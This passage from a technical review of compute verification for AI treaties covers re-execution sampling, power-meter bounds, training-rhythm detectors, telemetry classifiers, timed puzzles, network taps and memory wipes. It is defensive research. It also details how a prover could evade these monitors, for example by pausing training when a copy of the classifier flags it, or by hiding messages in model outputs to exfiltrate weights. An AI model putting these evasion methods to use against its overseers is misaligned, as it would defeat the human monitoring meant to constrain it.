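The 0.1 percent limit applies to the number of records, not the amount of compute. Suppose the prover with 20,000 chips declares all of its 43.2 million chip-hours in a million records, with half of the chip-hours in 1,000 large records and the other half in 999,000 small ones. The large records are 0.1 percent of all records, so 3,000 clean checks would not rule out that all the large ones are false. A prohibited run needs 5.56 million chip-hours, which 258 large records could cover. If those 258 were false, 3,000 checks would have a 54 percent chance of including at least one.

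The verifier can avoid this problem by sampling in proportion to declared compute. It picks a chip-hour at random and checks the piece of work the prover assigned to it. In the formula, p is then the false share of declared chip-hours. To hide the prohibited run, the prover would have to falsify at least 12.9 percent of the declared chip-hours, and 22 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching that. For the earlier fleet of a million chips, the share is 0.26 percent and the verifier needs about 1,160 checks.

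Sampling is therefore unlikely to limit the method if each check is reliable. But the calculation also assumes that the declared size of each job is correct, and a job can produce exactly the declared results while using much less compute than the prover claims.

### Overstated compute

A prover can overstate its compute by declaring duplicate jobs, though the verifier could require duplicates to be rare. Baker and colleagues consider two other ways a prover might overstate its compute, by declaring operations that don't affect the result or by declaring inference whose outputs it could have obtained with less compute than running the full model.

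Under the proposed check for inference, the verifier could require both the model's intermediate activations and its outputs to match, which would make shortcuts much harder to use. To find unnecessary operations, the verifier could examine the code with a compiler and an AI model, and compare the trained model's performance with what the declared compute would normally produce.

Baker and colleagues expect unnecessary operations to be the hardest to detect. Compilers can find some calculations whose results the program never uses. But an honest developer's training code also does work of little or no value, such as processing padding, so the verifier would have to decide how much waste is normal.

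Comparing a model's performance with what its declared compute should produce is too imprecise to verify that the work was done. If a run declared at 4 × 10^25 FLOP actually used 3 × 10^25, the difference of 10^25 FLOP would be enough for a prohibited run. But Shavit notes that a model's error falls only slowly as compute increases, so the model would perform only slightly worse than expected. Poor training data could have the same effect.

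### Is the argument circular?

Faking a convincing record may take a lot of compute, so re-execution gives stronger evidence if the prover has little to spare. Baker and colleagues suggest that compute accounting could show how much the prover has to spare. However, the accounts depend on re-execution to confirm that the declared jobs kept the chips busy, so each method seems to require that the other has already worked.

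The verifier can escape the circle if it knows how much a fake would cost. The total number of chip-hours comes from counting chips, so it does not depend on the declarations. Let s be the cost of faking a declaration as a share of the compute it declares. Then

hidden chip-hours ≤ unaccounted chip-hours + (1 − s) × declared chip-hours

If s is 1, a prover gains nothing by faking, because faking uses as much compute as doing the work. If the prover in the example declares all 43.2 million chip-hours, faking can free up enough compute for a prohibited run only if s is below 0.871. The verifier therefore has to show that faking takes at least 87.1 percent as much compute as honest work, but it does not have to assume anything about the prover's spare compute.

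This reasoning fails if the prover prepared the fakes in an earlier period or on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could supply a value during a job and require the results to depend on it, which would prove that the results did not exist beforehand. The verifier would still need another way to find hidden chips.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has shown s to be high enough. Jia and colleagues argued that it was at least 1 for the methods they considered, but Choi and colleagues report that later researchers found weaknesses in the scheme. Choi and colleagues' own tests address the published attacks that could work on large models, but do not rule out methods that need less compute. This seems to be the weakest point in the case for partial re-execution.

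### Non-AI workloads

AI chips also run other software, such as climate models. Shavit sees no straightforward way to tell from a chip whether it is training a model or doing something else. He would exempt some chips from monitoring at first and encourage provers to include more over time. The exemption would leave a gap in the accounts. In the example with 20,000 chips, a gap of 12.9 percent is enough for a prohibited run.

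Rerunning parts of these jobs can show that the declared results are right, but showing that the jobs needed the declared compute is harder. The jobs have no random starting weights to check and no recently learned text to test for, so the verifier would have to rely more on inspecting the code and on evidence of when the chips produced the results.

Baker and colleagues also suggest avoiding the problem where possible. The prover could move non-AI jobs to ordinary processors, or replace some of them with neural networks that the verifier already knows how to check. If the work isn't sensitive, the prover could let inspectors see it. None of this would help much with a classified simulation that needs AI chips, so the prover might have to run it on a small, isolated group of chips that the verifier can exclude from the total.

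### Checking without revealing secrets

To rerun a job, the verifier needs the prover's data, code and often its weights. Choi and colleagues assumed that the prover could trust the verifier with these, but rival states would not trust each other with them. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would supply the full record of a training run, so the verifier could confirm almost anything about that run, including the model's design and the data.

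Building such a data centre is difficult if each side suspects that the other has tampered with the chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a method that doesn't require chips both sides trust. The prover keeps the evidence and gives the verifier only hashes of it. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of the evidence to check. The hashes prevent the prover from changing its records once it knows which ones the verifier has chosen. The prover loads the sample into computers with no outside connection. Different machines run the same check, compare results, and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

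This design is a draft and still needs testing. Cankaya expects that such a system would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, to be politically and commercially acceptable. If a check failed, the prover would disclose more information in agreed stages until the parties could tell whether the cause was an error or cheating.

Storing the evidence creates a privacy problem, because rerunning inference requires the prover to keep its customers' prompts. Some AI companies promise certain customers that they will not store their prompts, which could include medical records or government secrets.

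### How close are zero-knowledge proofs?

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation gives a certain result without revealing its inputs, so the verifier would not need to see the prover's data or rerun anything. These proofs are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 600-token answer would take more than 18 days.

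Proofs of training are at an even earlier stage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a system that takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of a limited kind of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model, and they know of none that has handled a larger model. Existing systems also convert the model's numbers to a format with exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

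One paper proposes proving only randomly chosen parts of a run, using the chips' own floating-point arithmetic. It estimates that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. Nobody has built the system yet, and the paper lists 13 problems that researchers still have to solve. Even a finished system would need other checks to catch overstated compute, because proving that a calculation is correct does not prove that all of it was necessary.

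The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* points out that most frontier models are instead mixture-of-experts models. Reinforcement learning also accounts for a growing part of what frontier models can do. For at least the next few years, a verifier will probably have to rerun samples of the work in a secure facility.

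## How closely can power readings fix the total?

Power readings alone leave too much uncertainty to rule out a large hidden run. Every operation uses energy, so a meter outside the chips gives some evidence of how much they computed without relying on the prover's software. But the energy per operation varies widely. In experiments on one type of chip, a verifier who knew only the power draw and the number format could have missed hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of the chip's peak capacity, and possibly as much as 116 percent. Power readings are more useful for detecting that a cluster is training a model than for measuring how much training it did.

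### From energy to operations

Under option B, the verifier has to count the operations the chips performed. Baker and colleagues suggest multiplying the chips' power draw at each moment by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy, and adding up the results over time:

total operations = ∫ power × operations per joule dt

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 300 watts for an hour uses 1.08 million joules. If it averages 5 × 10^11 operations per joule, it performs 5.4 × 10^17 operations.

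Power is the easier of the two quantities to measure. A few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but they would also record power used for cooling, networking and ordinary processors, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract. Metering each chip would avoid this, but the prover might have to alter its servers to fit thousands of sensors.

Baker and colleagues would estimate the operations per joule from the chips' temperature, cooling and wear, and from tests on reference chips. They think the error may be small for any given workload. The verifier could narrow the estimate further by assuming that the prover runs its chips as fast as the power and temperature limits allow. This assumption would not hold for provers that prioritize fast replies.

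### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip draws some power whenever it is on, and more when its circuits switch. According to *Energy Calculus* (2026), an A100 draws 40 to 60 watts when idle and can reach 300 to 400 watts at full load. A chip working at 10 percent of its capacity therefore draws much more than 10 percent of its full power, and performs fewer operations per joule than it would at full load.

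For the switching part, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses a standard formula from chip design:

energy per operation = share of the circuitry that switches × capacitance per operation × voltage²

Capacitance is the amount of charge a circuit stores per volt. Here it depends on the number format and on how far the data travel. Clock speed does not appear in the formula, because a chip that runs twice as fast draws the extra power for half as long. However, a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation.

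The number format makes the largest difference. In the paper's experiments on an A100, changing only the format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5. The highest-energy 32-bit operations used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the lowest-energy 8-bit operations used 0.79. Software can also produce 32-bit results from 16-bit operations. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that this made large matrix multiplications about 40 percent more energy-efficient on a GB200 chip.

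Power draw also depends on the data being processed. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes that processing random numbers uses more energy because more bits flip from one clock cycle to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a test in which an A100 drew 67 percent more power multiplying random matrices than matrices of fixed values, although it ran about 4 percent slower. In *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025), a newer chip stayed below 200 watts when multiplying zeros but quickly reached its 350-watt limit with random numbers.

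Fetching a number from a chip's main memory can take about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory close to the arithmetic circuits. A large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times, so the choice of memory changed the energy per operation by only 4 percent in the A100 experiments. The difference would probably be larger for text generation, which reuses data less.

Power settings and temperature also affect efficiency. *Green500* (2026), an account of preparing a computer cluster for an energy-efficiency ranking, reports that limiting its GPUs to 450 watts instead of 700 cut performance by 11 percent and energy use by 20 percent. The GPUs therefore performed 25 percent more operations per joule. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) found temperature differences of up to 27 percent between the front and rear chips in one H200 cluster,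 and the hotter chips lowered their clock speeds to avoid overheating. A verifier who tested a few chips under one set of conditions could easily misjudge the efficiency of the rest.

### How much hidden work could a power meter miss?

Kimpson, Baker and Graham turned this uncertainty into a single number in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, published in October 2026:

β = largest hidden computation the power readings cannot exclude ÷ machine capacity

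Machine capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform during the period at its peak speed in the declared number format. The calculation assumes that the meter is perfect and, as before, that the declared work took place.

Two limits determine β. The first comes from energy. The verifier can raise an alarm only if the machine uses more energy than the declared work could plausibly need. If the declared work actually needed less than that, the difference is available for hidden work:

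energy limit = [h × (r_high − r_low) + overhead range ÷ peak speed] ÷ r_hidden

Here h is the declared work as a share of machine capacity, r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energies per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest possible energy per hidden operation. The overhead range is the uncertainty, in watts, about the power the machine draws for anything other than computing.

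The second limit comes from time. Even at peak speed, the declared work takes up a share h of the period, so hidden work can use only the rest:

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

The factor γ is the peak speed in the hidden work's number format divided by the peak speed in the declared format. β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work provides more cover for hidden work but leaves less time for it, so β is highest where the two limits are equal.

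The researchers then measured each quantity on an A100. Declared 16-bit operations each used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending on the data and the memory traffic. The overhead range was 41.2 watts, based on 25 readings of idle power and a 5 percent allowance for meter error. The researchers also repeated a ten-second test with the same declared work and increasing amounts of hidden work, and measured how much the energy use rose. Each hidden operation used at least 0.51 picojoules in 8-bit format and 0.76 in 16-bit format.

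In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, the overhead range adds 0.13 picojoules per operation of capacity:

energy limit = [0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) + 0.13] ÷ 0.51 = 1.16

time limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

β can exceed 1 because it measures capacity in 16-bit operations, while the hidden work can use the faster 8-bit format. If the hidden work also had to use a 16-bit format, β would be 0.66.

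The 1.16 figure is an upper bound because it combines the worst value of every quantity, and a real machine might not be able to reach them all at once. To find a lower bound, the researchers compared honest runs with runs that contained hidden work but used the same total energy. The largest amount of hidden work that passed the energy check was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

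Even these bounds leave out some sources of uncertainty. The researchers could not control the chip's clock, so the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules covers only a narrow band of clock speeds. They estimate from the chip's physics that varying the voltage could change the energy per operation by another factor of about 1.5. They also read the energy from the chip's own sensor. A meter on the power cable would include power conversion losses and some of the energy used for cooling, which would make the overhead harder to determine.

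### Which additional information helps most?

The bound becomes much tighter if the verifier knows more about the declared work or can make assumptions about the hidden work. The next table applies the results to the cluster of 20,000 chips in the earlier examples. Capacity in β means peak capacity, so over 90 days the cluster's capacity is

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.776 million seconds = 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP

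The H100's 16-bit peak is slightly below the round figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* gives the peak as 989 trillion operations per second, based on 132 processing units that each perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 GHz.

Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Hidden work the readings could miss |
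|---|---|---|
| The power draw and the declared number format | 1.16 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-execution at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hidden operations take as much energy as those of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The chips were never in their lowest-power idle state | 0.059 | 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

A prohibited run of 10^25 FLOP would use 6.4 percent of the cluster's capacity, so β has to be below 0.064 to exclude it. Only the last row meets this limit, by a margin of 8 percent.

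Re-execution brings the largest absolute reduction, from 1.16 to 0.34. The verifier can run the declared work on its own chips and measure how much energy the work needs, instead of allowing for the whole range. This works only if the verifier also knows the prover's clock speed, and with it the voltage. Otherwise β stays at about 1. The researchers know of no ready-to-use method for determining the clock speed, but they suggest that an antenna near the servers might detect it.

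The figure of 0.34 also depends on the assumption that the energy per operation differs by only 0.05 picojoules between the verifier's chips and the prover's. Measurements on three other A100s agreed with those on the first to within 2 to 3 percent, which supports the assumption for chips of the same model. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, as the researchers think it might be between chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

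The assumption about hidden work gives the largest proportional reduction, almost fivefold. The minimum of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which would not train a model. When the researchers ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in 8-bit format on real text, each operation took at least 2.53 picojoules. This figure is more realistic for useful work, but it comes from two configurations of a single layer, and the verifier cannot check that a cheat's operations would use as much energy.

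Most of the remaining uncertainty in the last row comes from the overhead. If the verifier could measure it with a trusted sensor, β would fall to 0.030, or 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the cluster.

### Why 0.059 does not make option B safe

The conversion to 20,000 chips is only an illustration, because the measurements come from single A100s. The researchers don't offer a bound for a whole data centre, where the prover can also choose how to divide the declared work among the chips.

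The amount of work a prover could hide also grows with time, because it could keep its energy per operation low indefinitely. At a β of 0.059, it could hide 10^25 FLOP on the cluster in 98 days and 3.7 × 10^25 in a year. On the fleet of a million chips, it could hide 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 45 prohibited runs.

Recomputation adds a further uncertainty. A power meter records the energy of every operation, including repeats, but the formula for β holds only if the verifier knows how many operations the declared work took. In the earlier example, full recomputation added 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP to a declared run of 4 × 10^25. That addition is 8.6 percent of the cluster's capacity, more than the 5.9 percent that power readings leave uncertain at best. A verifier who could not tell whether the prover had recomputed would have to allow for both uncertainties.

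A power meter alone therefore can't supply the count that option B needs. It could still rule out very large discrepancies or help check another method of counting.

### Looking for the rhythm of training

A verifier may learn more from power readings by looking at how they change over time. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all compute for a moment and then exchange results, usually about once a second. Computing takes more power than communicating, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls with each training step. Inference serves many separate requests and doesn't produce this regular pattern.

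In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, also published in October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a single meter for a whole data centre could detect this rhythm. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated the readings. They took their model of training from earlier research on how AI affects electricity grids and built the inference model themselves. In each simulation, one large job accounted for 90 percent of the AI load's peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

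Finding a fixed rhythm would be easy, but the time per training step drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. The detector therefore divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each. In every frame, it measures the strength of the power variation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only slowly from frame to frame:

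score = (total signal strength along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ number of frames

The signal strength is the natural logarithm of the power variation at that frequency divided by the median for the frame. A standard algorithm, also used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches, finds the path with the highest score. The detector reports training if that score exceeds a threshold set so that 1 percent of five-minute periods without a large training run would cause a false alarm.

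The detector found every training run when the frequency drifted moderately, and 96 percent at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with no drift but only 23 percent with moderate drift. The meter can be simple, but it needs to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent.

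The researchers also tested eight ways of concealing training. The most effective hid the run in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day of monitoring, the detector still caught 87 percent of these runs, with a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per day. Most of the remaining 13 percent would probably have escaped this test however long it continued.

In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the strongest concealment method needed 93 percent more compute to train the model equally well, or 81 percent more after the researchers tuned the training settings. If the 93 percent penalty also applied to large models, it would help compute accounting, because a prover would have to use 1.93 × 10^25 FLOP to get the model that an ordinary run of 10^25 FLOP would produce. In the 20,000-chip cluster, that would take 24.8 percent of the chip-hours instead of 12.9 percent.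 Nobody has tested whether the penalty is as high for frontier models, or whether a concealment method with a smaller penalty exists.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in the simulations. The detector responds to any regular rhythm, whatever causes it. In a separate test with more elaborate detectors, five kinds of non-training load, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, looked like training at least 97 percent of the time. The chips' power management can also produce a slow cycle. Some data centres may install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the grid, which could remove the signal unless the verifier puts its meter between that equipment and the chips.

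For option C, which matches physical signatures with declared work, these results suggest that a verifier could catch a large training run on a cluster that was supposed to be doing inference. They don't show that it could find an undeclared run alongside a declared one, since both would have a rhythm. The detector also can't measure how much compute a run used. In the simulations, the main run always had at least 20 percent of the load, but a prohibited run spread over 90 days would need only 12.9 percent of the cluster's chip-hours.

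### Matching the current of a single chip

Measurements on real chips support the same conclusion, though only at a small scale. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It detected three of four kinds of disguised training at least 99 percent of the time. It detected the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent when they added a second test. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

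That classifier learns to recognize training. In November 2026, Kimpson came closer to option C with a monitor that learns to recognize only the declared work and flags anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The monitor depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm stayed on for almost all of the time the chip was idle. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss every hidden episode without raising any alarms, so the absence of alarms does not prove compliance. Kimpson recommends testing the monitor regularly with known training runs. The verifier also needs recordings from several days. In one check, a monitor using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the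 same kind of work on other days.

An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, which may or may not have been training. The experiments used one small model on one chip, with three kinds of declared activity. A commercial data centre runs many models under changing loads, so the verifier would need a reference recording for each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how quickly the number of recordings would grow.

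## Could chip counters, network taps or memory tests do better?

A secure counter inside each chip would give a much better total than power readings, but the counters in today's chips are not secure against a prover who controls the machine. Network taps and memory tests require less trust in the chips, but they give only indirect evidence of how much computing took place because they don't count operations.

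| Instrument | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters already in chips | Operations or busy time | The chip, its firmware and the prover's software | In everyday use, but not secure |
| Secure processor attached to each chip | Operations and idle time, linked to particular jobs | The processor, its enclosure and its supply chain | Design only |
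| Telemetry classifier | Whether a chip is training a model | The chip's sensors and the software that reads them | Tests on machines with up to eight chips |
| Timed puzzles | How much capacity a chip has to spare | Its own figures for how fast the chip can answer | Tests on single chips |
| Network taps | Data entering and leaving a cluster | The physical security of the building and its cables | Design based on existing components |
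| Memory tests | Whether a machine has room for hidden data | Its own figures for memory size and response times | Small trials |

### On-chip counters and signed receipts

An H100 can already count floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data traffic, among other things, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Adapting these counters would be the cheapest form of on-chip metering. The study of Nvidia's own fleet showed how useful they are to an owner who wants accurate figures, but a dishonest prover would want to falsify them. Chipmakers designed the counters for debugging, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them.

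A more secure meter would have to be part of the chip's design. One proposal that Ansari reviews would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each tracking a usage allowance that runs down as the chip computes. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use at most 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. If the verifier issued the allowances, it would know the maximum total computation in advance.

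*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* instead proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor". This processor would sit between the chip and everything else, with access to all the data and instructions going in and out. It would use a private key to sign statements about the chip's work. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the key, so the chip could no longer produce valid receipts.

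The verifier could check that each chip's receipts for work and idle time add up to the 2,160 hours in 90 days, then do the same for the whole cluster. In the earlier example with 20,000 chips, the receipts would show 27.8 million chip-hours for the declared run and 15.4 million idle chip-hours, for a total of 43.2 million. The processors could also combine their figures and release only a conclusion, such as that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP.

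Recomputation and a secret run would add to the chip counters' total in the same way. Receipts that link operations to results could distinguish the two. A repeated forward pass helps produce the declared run's gradients, so its operations would belong on that run's receipts, whereas a secret run's operations would lead to a different set of weights. The verifier would then not have to assume a recomputation ratio, as it would with simple counting.

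It is difficult to build a processor that two rival states both trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes making the design open source and having all parties monitor the supply chain. Cankaya recommends that researchers give this goal a much lower priority, because an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is very hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

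That history is a good reason to doubt that rival states will soon agree on a shared meter. A national regulator that trusts its country's chipmakers would have an easier task, though it would still have to stop owners from tampering with the hardware.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a use of secure hardware that involves no counting. Encrypted links between chips could limit how many can work together, which could help a verifier confirm that small groups of chips are isolated and leave them out of the accounts.

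### Why recognising training does not give a total

Telemetry is the routine readings that software collects from a chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine of these readings, sampled once a second, are enough to recognise training. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. Collecting them doesn't slow the chip down or reveal the model's weights or data.

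The researchers recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time about whether a chip was training.

The researchers then spent five rounds trying to defeat the classifier with 20 families of disguises, retraining it after each round. Some disguises hid a few training steps among many inference requests. In the last round, the researchers used their knowledge of how the classifier worked. One program ran its own copy of the classifier and paused training whenever the copy's estimated probability of training was 30 percent or more. These disguises escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time.

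After retraining on examples of the same disguises, the classifier caught all of them. When the researchers left one disguise out of the training data, the classifier detected it only 43 to 87 percent of the time. Kimpson notes that such a classifier learns only from the evasions the verifier anticipated.

The classifier did better with training spread over several chips, which it caught at least 99.6 percent of the time, even when the disguise was new to it. This is encouraging because a large run needs many chips, but the largest machines tested had only eight.

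Even a perfect classifier would not give the verifier a total operation count. It can label an hour of a chip's time as training, but the chip might have performed 3.6 × 10^17 operations in that hour at 10 percent utilisation, or five times as many at 50 percent. The classifier would also give the same label to a declared training run and to a secret run hidden inside it.

Even a small error rate also produces many false alarms across a large fleet. The classifier mistook other work for training about 3.1 percent of the time. If the 20,000 chips in the example ran only inference for 90 days, that rate would produce 1.3 million chip-hours of apparent training, about a quarter of what a prohibited run needs. A million chips would produce 66 million, enough for almost 12 runs. The verifier could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know their rate very precisely for that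 prover's mix of work.

The prover must also be unable to fake the readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending them, and checks that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Telemetry therefore has some of the same trust problems as on-chip metering.

### Testing a chip with timed puzzles

Monfared and colleagues wanted a method that works even if the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. Their verifier sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. They tried three kinds of puzzle on Nvidia's T4 and H100 chips: searches for a number with a particular hash, long calculations that a chip can't speed up by working in parallel, and large matrix multiplications. In the hash and matrix tests, answers took longer when the chip was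 also running a larger language model.

The matrix puzzles are the most relevant to AI because they use the same circuits as training. In the experiments, the matrices were 32,768 entries wide, so each multiplication took about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. The verifier can check the answer with far less work. If the chip claims that the product of matrices A and B is C, the verifier chooses a random list of numbers, r, and checks whether

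A × (B × r) = C × r

This check takes about 10,000 times fewer operations than multiplying the matrices again. If r contains random zeros and ones, a wrong answer passes at most half the time in exact arithmetic. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which reduces that limit to about 3 percent.

Puzzles of this kind might help account for idle time. A prover that can't show that its chips were idle could have them solve puzzles instead, and the verifier would know how many operations the answers required. But this would waste electricity, and in the experiments, language models ran noticeably slower when hash puzzles ran continuously on the same chip.

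Response times are a less precise way to judge what else a chip is doing. How long a hash puzzle takes to solve depends on luck, so the times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. The verifier would have to average about 1,200 response times to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent slowdown with a 5 percent false alarm rate.

Monfared and colleagues did not set detection thresholds or measure error rates. Their method also allows another chip of the same type to solve the puzzle. That would be a serious weakness in compute accounting, because a prover could have hidden chips solve the puzzles while the declared chips did something else.

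### Network records and later challenges

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the prover stored the traffic itself. The verifier could later pick some of the hashes at random for the kind of secure rerun that Cankaya describes.

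In this design, the two sides never have to trust the same processor. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibres, so the prover can recompute the hashes and confirm that the taps send nothing else. To stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic, another device overwrites unused parts of each data packet with random numbers that both sides helped to choose, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule so their timing can't encode anything.

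Network taps at the edge of a cluster would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out, though they would not directly prevent the training. The largest remaining leak is the answers that AI models send to users. The prover can encode a message in them through small changes, which can pass the check because reruns can differ slightly from the original.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token, or 40 million bits per second from 200,000 chips at full capacity. At that rate, the prover could send out the 810 gigabytes of weights of a 405-billion-parameter model in less than two days. Exact reruns could prevent most of this leak, but the prover could instead keep the model inside the cluster and use it there.

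For compute accounting, the verifier also needs to know how busy the declared work kept the chips. Cankaya suggests that reruns could reveal this, because the rounding errors in the results confirm details such as the batch size. The verifier could use these details to simulate how much memory and arithmetic capacity the work used, then compare the simulation with the number of tokens the cluster produced.

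Suppose a simulation shows that each chip could generate 2,000 tokens per second with the declared settings, but the network records show an average of 1,500. That leaves a quarter of the chips' time unexplained. For 20,000 chips over 90 days, that is 10.8 million chip-hours, almost enough for two prohibited runs.

A calculation like this would be more precise than option A's assumed utilisation, but Cankaya does not report results yet. It could also miss some hidden work, because a chip could produce tokens at the expected rate and still have spare arithmetic capacity. One disguise in Kimpson's experiments used this spare capacity by running training as a second process alongside inference.

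Training is harder to monitor this way because reruns don't reveal how many operations the chips repeated, and most of the traffic stays inside the cluster. For inference, Cankaya thinks the taps could surround groups of a few hundred chips. For training, they might have to surround the whole cluster or sample the much faster links inside it.

### Filling memory to leave no room for hidden work

A secret training run has to keep its weights and activations in memory. If the verifier can show that a machine's memory is full of other data, the machine has no room for such a run.

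In a memory wipe, the prover fills all the memory with random data that the verifier has specified. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations within a strict time limit. If the prover had kept something else there, it would have to recalculate the missing data or fetch it from another device, and the answer would arrive too late.

In a post for the engineering company Amodo Design, samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, explains how to do this without sending huge amounts of data. The verifier sends a short code, and the machine expands it into the full data by calculating hashes. Each value depends on earlier ones, so recovering a discarded value takes many steps. The test is secure if

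hashes the prover can calculate within the time limit < hashes needed to recover a discarded value

Amodo's processor could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond time limit. The engineers therefore arranged the data so that recovering any value would take at least 65,536 hashes.

The engineers first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, where it wiped an attached drive and more than 1.9 of the 2 gigabytes of memory. They then measured its speed on H200 hardware. From these measurements, samdorey estimates that wiping the memory of a server with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take more than 24 hours. The drive they tested was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second but averaged only about 170 when they filled it completely.

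The verifier has to wipe all the connected machines at once, or the prover could move hidden data from one to another. Response times might reveal such a move, because fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, while reading it from the machine's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has shown this difference over a network.

A wipe proves only that a machine held no hidden data at that moment, but regular wipes could force a secret run to start over each time. The 20,000 chips in the example provide 3.36 million chip-hours a week, while a prohibited run needs 5.56 million at 50 percent utilisation. Complete weekly wipes could therefore rule out the run on this cluster even if the verifier knew nothing else about the chips' work. This would work only if the prover couldn't save the unfinished model elsewhere and reload it,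 so the verifier would probably need network taps as well.

Wiping the chips' memory every week would take about 0.4 percent of their time, or 14 percent if disks were wiped too. Weekly wipes would be too infrequent for a fleet of a million chips, which could complete a prohibited run in less than six hours.

Monfared and colleagues tested a version of the memory test that runs alongside normal work. They kept 60 gigabytes of test data in an H100's memory and queried it at random times. Answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. A 72-billion-parameter language model didn't fit alongside the test data and pushed some of it out, which caused a visible delay.

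This test barely slowed other work, but the data took up most of the chip's memory. That is a particular problem for training because it would force the prover to recompute more activations, which would widen the gap between declared and performed operations.

### How soon could a verifier use these instruments?

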